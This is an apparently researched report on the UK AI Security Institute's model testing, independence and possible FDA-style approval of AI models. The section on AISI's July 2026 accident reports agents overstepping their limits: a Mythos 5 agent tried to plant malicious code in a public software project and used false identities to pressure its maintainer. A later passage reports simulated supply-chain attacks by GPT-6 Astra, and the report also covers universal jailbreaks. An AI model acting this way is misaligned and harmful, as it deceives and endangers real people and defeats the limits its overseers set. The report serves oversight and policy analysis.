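AISI also tries to break models' protections. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on two years of testing, it had found universal jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested. Some newer protections, particularly those against biological misuse, took far more time and skill to defeat, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. Protections can therefore still deter or delay an attacker. In February 2026 AISI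 announced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, which may shorten that delay.

The same 2025 report covers the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, such as obtaining computing resources or passing identity checks. Models' success rate on simplified versions of these tasks rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent by mid-2025. AISI still considered it unlikely that a model could do this in the real world.

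AISI studies persuasion through experiments with people. It published a large study of conversational AI in the journal Science in December 2025. In September 2025, it also reported on how people use AI to find political information and whether chatbots inform or mislead voters.

### AISI's own accident

In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing acted against real people on the internet. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the test compared two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs an agent went outside the simulation, and AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run.

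In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press the person in charge to accept the code, but that person refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human caution prevented it.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so none of them had to break out of the test system. It had also switched off the classifiers. According to OpenAI, the instructions named some systems as out of bounds but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. That mistake cannot be the full explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions.

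AISI staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. AISI concedes that it had allowed open internet access since a time when models were weaker and did not reconsider the risk soon enough.

The 10 runs out of 122 that went wrong do not show that such agents misbehave 8 per cent of the time. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used public messages and accounts that it had left. The runs therefore influenced one another, but the calculations above assume that they were independent. AISI also does not know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

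AISI has since restricted internet access in these tests and begun to introduce live monitoring and extra checks that each task has a permitted solution. It carried out its own investigation of the accident but said it intended to have METR do an independent review. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the work still to do, and on 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

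In September AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for similar behaviour, this time entirely in simulation. The test checked whether the model would attempt a supply-chain attack (corrupting software that other people rely on) without being asked. AISI reported on 28 September that Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, however, Astra received fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol (34 against 73), according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results can be true, since a model may behave better than its predecessor in most situations and worse in one dangerous kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. AISI's test is useful because it covered one of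 those settings.

### What the tests have changed

AISI's work has most directly affected model protections. OpenAI, for example, changed those of GPT-5.5 after AISI's tests. There is no clear public evidence that an AISI finding has ever delayed a release. Anthropic announced its six-week delay on 30 November 2026, the same day the government published a warning from AISI, but the press account does not link the two events.

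AISI's results have also reached people outside the AI industry. In April 2026, two ministers told business leaders in a letter that AI models were becoming capable of hacking work that used to need rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). The Record reports that the letter cited AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview. A company can act on such a warning by updating its software, whatever the AI developer decides to do.

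Some people think the danger from Mythos Preview was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking and its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a reasonable objection to using test scores to predict damage, which also depends on who uses a model and how well their targets are defended. It does not undermine AISI's narrower finding about poorly defended networks.

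### From test results to warnings

AISI moved closer to setting standards on 12 October 2026, when it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The paper gives AISI's view of the challenges facing developers and the technical practices they most urgently need. AISI plans to develop these practices with industry and others, but developers don't have to follow them.

AISI's directors gave a much broader warning in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, dated 29 November. The government published it the next day as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Although they were "highly uncertain", they wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate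 for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. Developers already use their models to help make the next ones, and de Zoete and Burnikell thought the full process had come "a lot closer in recent months". Clear signs might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* (2026), which retells a Politico report.

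The letter is an expert judgement that AISI's hacking scores cannot confirm. The scores show that AI's hacking abilities are growing quickly, but not whether developers will be able to control a much more capable system. Burnham nevertheless responded to the warning by announcing a government committee on AI and saying that he would seek an international agreement through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. One of his principles for the agreement is independent verification of how developers manage risk.

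## How independent is the UK institute of companies and governments?

The British government funds AISI, so developers don't control its budget. But developers decide whether it can test their models before release, and ministers can change its leaders, remit and place in government without asking Parliament. The US government can disrupt its work too, as it did in September 2026.

### A directorate without legal powers

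No act of Parliament set up AISI or defines its job. It began as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham abolished when he became prime minister in July 2026. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The web page where AISI published the letter by de Zoete and Burnikell still names the old department as its parent.

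AISI cannot demand a model, stop a release or fine anyone. British regulators also lack the power to test an AI system before its release or block one they consider too dangerous, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, published in September 2026. The committee, made up of MPs and peers, found that British laws that could cover AI apply mainly once a system is in use, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers.

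Voluntary access had gaps from the beginning. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that by May 2024 a committee of MPs had found the institute could not access some developers' models. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access.

Developers have good reasons to cooperate with AISI. Its staff may find a flaw before criminals do, at no cost to the company. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits them with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. A company can also tell customers that a government has tested its model. And as long as most developers cooperate, ministers have less reason to pass a law requiring them to.

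AISI has more to lose, because a developer can respond to a harsh finding by refusing to share its next model, or by sharing it for fewer days and with the filters left on. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a finding for this reason, and it has published many findings unwelcome to developers, including that it broke the protections of every frontier model it had tested by the end of 2025. But outsiders cannot see any findings it chose not to publish.

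### The dispute of September and October 2026

On 12 June, the US Department of Commerce barred everyone but US nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered even foreign employees of American companies and the cyber defenders of allied countries. The department lifted the ban less than three weeks later, and by late July AISI was using Mythos 5 in its tests. Other countries' institutes took the ban as a warning. According to Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar move.

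On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a version with looser protections, for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic did not give the model to AISI before the launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. Anthropic said that access was restricted to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, British officials feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist. The same article repeats the newspaper's claim that no developer had ever before kept a major model from AISI until launch, which seems to conflict with what MPs found in 2024. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower and safer claim that AISI had never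 before missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access that month in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He also told Byrne that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost access to every company's models.

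On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham met President Trump in New York the same day, on a trip during which he promoted AISI as a leader in AI safety. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appeared in Business Standard. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

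The US government's stated reason had some merit. A model that is good at hacking could be turned against American systems, and an official told Politico that the aim was to secure those systems before sharing such models with partners. The official also claimed that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model", whereas Bloomberg described it as a change. Both accounts may be true if American testers had always gone first but had previously worked faster. But if the American review continues after a model's release, a foreign institute cannot test the model beforehand, and the three models of 22 September were already out when Politico published its report.

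The Telegraph reported on 11 October that AISI had regained its access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched without AISI's involvement more than three weeks before the Politico report.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the next day that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models". He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's report. The Indian Express points out that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. The public therefore cannot tell exactly which models AISI lost access to or which it regained. Narayan was confident that testing would continue, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

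AISI is 5,000 miles from Silicon Valley and is funded by British taxpayers. That distance may well help it resist the companies' way of thinking, but it did not protect it from the US government, which has power over the companies that own the models. The White House wanted an American review first because the companies were American, which put AISI at a disadvantage as a foreign institute.

A British law giving AISI a right of access would have helped only partly. Anthropic could not have withheld Mythos 5.1 by choice if it wanted to keep selling in Britain. A company could also have cited the British law to turn down the White House's request in September. But the June ban was an order under export control rules. A developer facing both such an order and a conflicting British law would have to break one of them or leave the British market, and most would probably obey their home government.

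### Independence from British ministers

AISI is also exposed to pressure from its own government. Burnham's reorganisation put it in the same ministry as the government's AI strategy and the drive to get civil servants using AI. The ministry also has a new AI Taskforce, meant to help the country grow richer through AI. The ministers who receive AISI's warnings are therefore also responsible for promoting the technology, and may not welcome a warning for that reason alone.

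The move also shows that AISI's position has little protection. A prime minister could relocate it in a day, and a later one could shrink or close it. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise their departments at random. Such departures would harm an institute that depends on about a hundred specialists, many of whom could earn more at a developer. However, Hogarth evidently felt free to criticise the prime minister's decision.

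The government chose Hogarth, and no law gives him or AISI's directors a fixed term or limits the grounds on which ministers could replace them. The institute's vice-chair is also a government adviser. This dual role brings technical knowledge close to decision-makers, which Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, counts among the strengths of the British system. But someone who helped shape a policy may find it awkward to publish evidence that it is failing.

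Ministers can change what AISI studies just as easily. Peter Kyle announced the 2025 change of name in a speech and wrote to the relevant committee of MPs ten days later, listing the risks the institute would concentrate on, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). Parliament did not vote on the new remit. The remit is easy to defend, since these are serious dangers and a small institute has to choose. But a later minister could use the same method to remove a subject that embarrassed the government or annoyed an ally.

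AISI also has no guaranteed right to publish. Burnham decided to publish its directors' warning of 29 November and told MPs that he would release the letter that afternoon, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The letter supported the policy he was announcing that day. If it had undermined the policy, he could have withheld it. A journalist might have requested it under freedom of information law, but that law has exemptions for policy advice. AISI does publish unflattering material, most obviously about its own accident in July, but it does so by custom and with ministers' consent.

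AISI's relations with Parliament have been uneven. Byrne's committee asked in July 2026 to meet AISI and got no confirmation until September, when AISI offered a date on which Parliament was not sitting. In a letter of 7 September, copied to Narayan, Byrne (2026) told de Zoete that public institutions should not treat Parliament like this. AISI gave evidence on 13 October, on a panel with senior government officials. The delay may have been ordinary bureaucratic slowness, but MPs had to rely on a sharply worded letter because AISI answers to Parliament only through ministers.

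Some of the people who shaped British AI policy have since taken jobs at Anthropic, an AI developer. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, became a senior adviser there. The official committee that vets former ministers' jobs did not think the role could reasonably be seen as a reward for his decisions in office. But it noted, in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, that he had introduced policies that might be seen as benefiting a company like Anthropic, and that he might have information useful to it. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, took a senior role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government what it had done to check for conflicts of interest before allowing him to take the role. Neither man runs AISI, and there is no evidence that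 either has influenced its tests, but the prospect of such jobs is a well-known route to regulatory capture.

### The Commons committee's proposal

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its own plan, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. Burnham's governing Labour Party has a majority on the committee, with seven of its eleven members. The report followed an October hearing at which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond to their evidence.

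The committee identifies ten gaps in British protection and wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The table lists the gaps beside the present position, as described by the Joint Committee on Human Rights and in a summary of the report by SCL, a British society for technology law.

| What is missing | Present position |
|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and acceptable risk | Companies set their own thresholds, which differ |
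| Legal powers to get access to models | AISI depends on voluntary agreements |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Developers judge whether they have met their own thresholds |
| Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Laws apply mainly once a system is in use |
| Compulsory, independently checked safety assessments before release | Regulators cannot test systems before release |
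| Compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | Reporting arrangements are fragmented |
| Power to restrict or stop dangerous work | Regulators cannot prevent a release |
| Stronger protection where a release is irreversible | Nobody can reliably recall some models once people have copied them widely |
| Clear liability and compensation | People have few effective ways to challenge harmful decisions |
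| Protection for whistleblowers | Contracts and the risk of losing money discourage staff from speaking |

Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate new regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent verification of a developer's claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service that nobody could make safe. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give evaluators meaningful access and have a system reassessed whenever its abilities, protections or use changed materially.

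Keeping the regulator separate from AISI makes sense because developers' engineers might tell AISI less if it could shut a service down, since every conversation with its staff would carry a legal risk. AISI would also have to defend its decisions in court, which would take time away from research. It is also sensible for ministers to set the limits, because no test can determine how large a chance of disaster is worth accepting in exchange for better medicines or higher wages.

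A separate regulator would not, however, make AISI any more independent of ministers. They would set the limits and also control the body that tells them whether those limits are strict enough. Developers may also become more guarded with AISI once they know its evidence can lead to a ban. Air accident investigators have a similar problem, which the law addresses partly by restricting the use of witness statements in court. An AI law could protect some of what engineers tell AISI in the same way, but it could hardly protect the test results, since the regulator would need them.

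Geography also limits the regulator. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the other leading developers train their models mainly abroad. A British regulator could ban the sale of a model in Britain, but it could pause the model's training in Texas only by threatening such a ban, and it is unclear whether the British market is large enough for the threat to work.

### What the government plans

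The government has so far preferred to leave most AI to existing regulators. Narayan (2025) repeated its view that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament. This is reasonable for a hospital's diagnostic software, which a health regulator can judge better than a general AI agency. It suits frontier models less well, because some dangers arise at the developer before the model is sold. By October 2026 ministers were struggling to agree how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

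Burnham's statement to MPs on 30 November described the danger in stronger terms than any earlier statement, but went no further in proposing powers. He set out four principles. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the wrong hands. He wants other countries to adopt these principles through the G20. According to the official account, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

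The same statement includes a promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill toughens the rules for essential services such as hospitals and water companies, extends them to data centres and outside IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would help potential victims of AI hacking defend themselves. It is not a law on frontier models, and the statement mentions no other bill on them.

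Byrne says that Burnham adopted many of his committee's principles. Burnham did adopt many of its aims, especially independent checks and incident reporting, but the committee wanted a regulator to enforce them. By convention, governments answer such reports within two months, so a formal reply is not due until January 2027.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a broader AI bill covering the whole supply chain, with lighter duties for low-risk systems and a single regulator for all systems. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* mentions an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, the latest of several attempts by individual members to restrict AI development. Such bills seldom become law without the government's support.

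### The case for staying voluntary

Supporters of the present system can cite AISI's testing of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Star reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. AISI published its results six days after Anthropic announced the model, and two days later ministers wrote to business leaders about the danger. Farrell thinks that few governments have reacted so quickly to a new model. A developer that trusts a tester may also volunteer information that lawmakers would not think to require, such as an engineer's hunch about where a model is weak. If Britain made access compulsory, companies' lawyers might hand over only what the law required.

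The argument about trust is serious, but the argument about speed is weaker. Farrell attributes much of AISI's speed to administrative arrangements. The government pays AISI's technical experts about twice the normal civil service salary by counting them as research investment, and it has a shortcut for approving new posts. AISI could keep both arrangements if it also had a legal right of access. Farrell admires the institute but still thinks the British response lacked a crucial element, the power to enforce.

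Early access was the best argument for the voluntary system until September, when AISI lost it for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. One response is to depend less on early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help private British testing firms get established, support their accreditation, and do more research on subjects such as verifying what AI agents have done. They believe that a country that is not an AI superpower is well placed to act as an honest broker. Most of this work doesn't require unreleased models. But it would not give ministers early warning of a dangerous one, and an institute that helps build an industry may become reluctant to criticise the firms in it.

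### What AISI would need

Of the seven conditions for a credible overseer, AISI does best on skill and funding. It has more technical staff than most governments could assemble, and developers do not fund it. The Star puts its total government backing at £360 million. Ministers could still cut that budget after an unwelcome report, so a multi-year settlement would make its funding more secure.

Parliament could give AISI much of the independence it still lacks by following the precedent of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent public body that produces the official forecasts for the British economy and public finances. A 2011 act gives the office a right to the government information it needs and requires it to publish its reports. The finance minister cannot appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a committee of MPs. A similar act for AISI could protect its leaders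 and let it publish its findings, apart from details that would help an attacker. Ministers could then no longer change AISI's remit by giving a speech, which is one reason they may not want such an act.

AISI would not need the power to act on its findings if the regulator that *Guardrails for growth* proposes existed and had to respond publicly to those findings. It would still need outside supervision of its own security, since it investigated its July accident itself before turning to METR. A permanent inspector with the right to examine its test systems would be more convincing than an internal investigation, and a duty to give evidence to Parliament would mean MPs didn't have to wait as they did in the summer.

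The right of access is the hardest to secure, because an act of Parliament binds companies only as far as they care about doing business in Britain. AISI would also need an agreement with the United States that limits how long any American review can take and gives allied testers access to a model before it goes on sale. As far as the public knows, the access AISI regained in October rests on conversations between the two governments.

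## How does the FDA approve drugs, and could a regulator approve AI models the same way?

No company may sell a new drug in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). AISI has no such power over AI models. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner whose research helped create modern AI, wants a similar rule for them. In a podcast released on 6 October 2026, he said that drug companies have to do "about $1 billion worth of work" to convince the FDA. He called this "the very least we should have for AI", according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* reports that he joined a closed briefing for members of Congress around the same time. In November he proposed an international authority modelled on drug control, according to Libnanews' *AI: Hinton calls for pre-distribution controls*.

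An AI regulator could copy the order in which the FDA makes its decisions and require developers to show that their models should be approved. Drug trials would be much harder to copy because they test something far narrower than whether a general-purpose model is safe.

### From a new compound to an approved drug

A drug company starts with laboratory and animal tests. Before giving the drug to people, it must send the FDA the animal results, manufacturing information and a plan for the human trials. The agency has 30 days to respond, according to *Step 3*, part of its guide for patients. The FDA can impose a "clinical hold" if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, or if it cannot rule one out. A hold delays a trial or stops one already under way. Holds are rare. More often the agency suggests improvements, which the company may ignore as long as the trial meets federal standards.

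Trials in people usually run in three phases.

| Phase | People | Typical length | What the company learns | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | How much of the drug the body tolerates, and its immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More about safety, and how to design the larger trials | About 33% |
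| 3 | 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | Whether the drug works, and its less common side effects | 25–30% |

Multiplying these rates shows that about 6 or 7 in every 100 drugs get through all three phases. Companies abandon some of the others because the drugs don't work or wouldn't make money, so the figure does not measure how many dangerous drugs the trials catch. The phases also limit the harm from testing itself. If a drug damages the liver, researchers may discover this in a few dozen closely watched volunteers before thousands of patients take the drug.

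The company then applies to sell the drug and must include reports of all its studies. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete, and normally six to ten months to review it. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the ten months begin after those 60 days, as ProPharma's *What to Expect During the NDA Review Process* explains. A decision on such a drug under standard review comes about a year after the company applies.

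Doctors, statisticians, chemists and other specialists each examine their part of the application, but they do not repeat the trials. The agency relies on the company's data, so its inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld results, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. In an older guide, the FDA says it carries out 300 to 400 of these inspections a year and that about 3 per cent, or roughly ten, reveal serious problems. The agency also inspects the factory.

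If a drug raises difficult questions, the FDA may consult an advisory committee of outside experts, which includes a patient representative and hears comments from the public. The agency usually follows the committee's advice but does not have to. A senior official makes the final decision. If the FDA does not approve the drug, it sends the company a letter explaining what is wrong. The company can then supply more evidence, ask for a hearing or withdraw its application.

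The FDA calls a drug safe if its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks, so an approved drug can still cause harm. The agency may approve a cancer drug with side effects that it would not accept in a headache pill.

The FDA's *Step 5* explains that some risks appear only after a drug is approved. If a side effect strikes one person in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take the drug has about a 74 per cent chance of including no cases. The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports of harm, and can add warnings to the label or withdraw its approval. Under a draft procedure, it would check the reports on certain new drugs every week for three years, according to Citeline's *Postmarketing Safety*.

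### Who has to prove what

All these steps rest on the rule that the company must prove its product is safe, so missing evidence keeps the product off the market. If the regulator had to prove that the product was dangerous, the product would stay on sale while officials gathered evidence, and the company would have a reason not to look for problems.

Congress adopted this rule after two disasters. In 1937 a chemist at the drug company S.E. Massengill made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for throat infections. The company checked its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous, and shipped 633 crates. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. More than 100 people died, including children, and the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover what was left. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed proposal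 for approving AI models, opens with this story and compares Massengill's choice of tests with the freedom that AI developers had in 2024.

The next year, Congress required companies to send the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. But if the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling. Companies also routinely sent doctors new drugs to try on patients, according to American Nurse's *FDA marks 50 years of Kefauver-Harris amendment*.

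Thalidomide showed how risky this arrangement was. Doctors abroad prescribed it for insomnia and morning sickness, and more than 10,000 children in 46 countries were born with deformities. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve it for sale in the United States. Even so, officials linked the deformities of 17 children born there to the drug.

In October 1962 Congress changed the law again. Companies now had to show, with adequate and well-controlled studies, that a drug was effective as well as safe, which an official quoted by the FDA calls "a revolutionary requirement". The agency got 180 days for its review, and a company could no longer sell a drug until the FDA approved it. Under the old law, a drug was approved automatically if the FDA didn't object, so Kelsey had to object to keep thalidomide off the market.

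The rule also led to better evidence about medicines, because companies had little reason to pay for good trials until they needed the results to sell their drugs. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of large technology companies, treats this as one of the most useful lessons for AI. It points out that developers currently have reasons to avoid transparency. An AI developer that needed approval would have to run tests it would rather not run and show the regulator the results.

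### The FDA's record

The disasters explain why the FDA has its powers, but they don't show how well it uses them. The FDA has more resources than any body that tests AI. Its 2024 budget was $7.2 billion, about 90 times AISI's, although that also covers the regulation of food, cosmetics and medical devices.

Industry fees supply close to half of that budget. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that support the review of their applications, and in return the FDA agrees to targets for how quickly it decides. The agency says this arrangement has brought Americans new drugs as fast as anywhere in the world without making its reviews less thorough. AI Now objects that the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies that pay, which gives them leverage over it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by contrast, recommends compulsory industry fees to keep an AI regulator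 independent.

A compulsory fee is safer than the old system in Gujarat, where a plant could switch to a more lenient auditor, because drug companies cannot choose a different regulator. But Congress renews the fee programme every five years, after the FDA has negotiated its terms with industry, and companies can use those talks to press for faster decisions.

Rushed reviews may miss safety problems. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, and two colleagues published a study in the New England Journal of Medicine of drugs that the agency approved in the last two months before a deadline. These drugs had safety problems after approval more often than drugs it approved at other times. The pattern does not prove that haste was the cause, since the hardest cases may also take until the deadline. But it is a good reason to give a regulator enough staff to meet any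 deadline it is set.

The FDA also has less power over a drug once it is on sale. It wanted Amgen, an American drug company, to withdraw Tavneos, a treatment for a rare disease, but Amgen refused. Citeline's *Post-Marketing Regulation & Studies* notes that this could force the agency to go through a formal procedure to remove the drug. Before approval, the FDA could have kept Tavneos off the market by not approving it.

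The main argument against the FDA is that people die while good drugs are under review. If a new heart drug would save 1,200 people a year, a ten-month review means 1,000 deaths that the drug would have prevented. Nobody can identify those people, whereas the victims of a bad drug can be identified, and they or their families can sue. Officials who want to avoid blame may therefore be too cautious. The FDA's faster routes for serious illnesses prevent some of the deaths caused by delay, but not all of them.

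Delays in approving AI models could also do harm. While a model that can find flaws in hospital software waits for approval, criminals may find the flaws first. A longer delay is justified when the review might prevent greater harm. The argument for waiting is therefore stronger for a model that could help someone start an epidemic than for a drug, because a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it and doctors can stop prescribing it.

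The FDA is also open to political pressure. The president can dismiss its head at will, and AI Now recounts that during the COVID-19 pandemic some people proposed making it an independent agency to protect its scientific judgements. In March 2025 Peter Marks, the FDA's senior vaccine official, resigned under pressure and accused the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, of wanting officials to confirm misinformation. Approval power makes such pressure worse, because a politician who controls the agency can influence which products reach the market. Industry also influences the agency, partly because some FDA reviewers later take jobs with drug companies.

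### What approval would look like for AI

In his 2017 article, Andrew Tutt compared complex drugs with "black-box" algorithms, whose workings are hard to inspect. He argued that the United States could learn from the FDA's history instead of repeating it with AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, later based its proposal on interviews with 20 experts and on the FDA's rules for the riskiest medical devices. Salvador drew mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs, with some ideas from drug trials.

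The table combines their proposals into one sequence.

| Drug approval | Possible equivalent for a frontier model |
|---|---|
| Permission for human trials | Permission before a large training run |
| Three phases of trials | Tests at set points during training, then more demanding ones afterwards |
| Application and review | Review of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for a stated use |
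| Approval for a particular disease | Release to limited users or for limited purposes, then more widely |
| Reports of side effects | Reports of incidents and near misses |
| Withdrawal | Suspension of the service, and removal of copies where possible |

Salvador describes the early steps in the most detail. A developer would tell the regulator how much compute it planned to use. If the plan exceeded 10^26 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), the developer would need permission to train. In its application, it would describe the model and its training data, give a timetable, predict how well the model would perform at various points, and explain the protections and the security of the data centre.

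The predictions serve the same purpose as animal tests of a drug, which the FDA uses to judge what to expect in people. A developer that predicted too much ability would have to pay for protections it did not need, and one that predicted too little might have to pause training when the model exceeded the forecast. Developers would therefore have a reason to predict honestly and to get better at it. During training, developers would run cheap tests very often and thorough ones less often. A pause would work like a clinical hold, except that the regulator would be protecting outsiders as well as the people taking part.

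During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of requirements for release and an experiment to check each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would verify the results. Approval would come with conditions. For instance, the regulator might allow a model with strong hacking skills to be released only to companies that defend networks. Anthropic has already restricted Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, but it did so voluntarily.

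The Ada Lovelace Institute describes oversight after release in more detail. Developers and companies that build products on their models would have to report incidents and near misses, and restrict or withdraw a model that proved harmful. The regulator could investigate and demand new evidence. Cloud companies and websites that host models would help remove dangerous models, and an ombudsman might take complaints from the public.

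Aviation regulation is an appealing model for AI because commercial flying in the United States is so safe, a record that Salvador cites. But even a well-designed approval procedure can miss a fatal flaw, as it did when the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX before its crashes.

AI Now doubts that approval suits general-purpose models. It thinks the FDA's approach works best for finished products with a definite purpose, such as software that screens job applicants, because a regulator can check whether they do what the seller claims. For general-purpose models, it would at least require good documentation, and it suggests looking to financial regulation, which tries to stop one failure from spreading through the system. The Ada Lovelace Institute would require approval of the models themselves and separate approval of products that use them in high-risk areas.

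Whether a regulator should review AI models or the products built with them depends on the danger. A biased hiring tool does its harm in a particular job market, where an employment regulator can judge it. A model's ability to break into networks exists before anyone builds a product with it, and reviewing a thousand separate products would be a poor way to find that ability. For the dangers that prompted the calls for oversight in 2026, the model is the better place to start.

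### Deciding what counts as proof

Before a drug trial begins, the FDA and the company agree on an "endpoint", the result that will show whether the drug has worked. For a cancer drug, this might be how many patients are alive after five years. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable measure, because nobody can list all its uses, let alone all the ways it could do harm. Salvador, citing a 2024 paper by Carpenter and Ezell, says that drawing up a complete list of requirements is one of the hardest parts of any approval system.

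A regulator could set endpoints for particular dangers rather than a universal one, just as the FDA agrees on different endpoints for different diseases. To judge the risk of biological weapons, the regulator could compare how well beginners do harmless tasks that need similar skills, with and without the model's help, as AISI does in its most serious cases. It would decide beforehand how large a difference would block the release.

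The FDA sometimes approves a drug based on a "surrogate endpoint", an early sign that is likely to predict a real benefit. It approved most HIV drugs because they lowered the amount of virus in the blood, and required the companies to confirm later that patients benefited. It approved Gleevec for leukaemia because the drug reduced the number of cancerous cells in patients' bone marrow. If later studies do not confirm the benefit, the agency can withdraw its approval.

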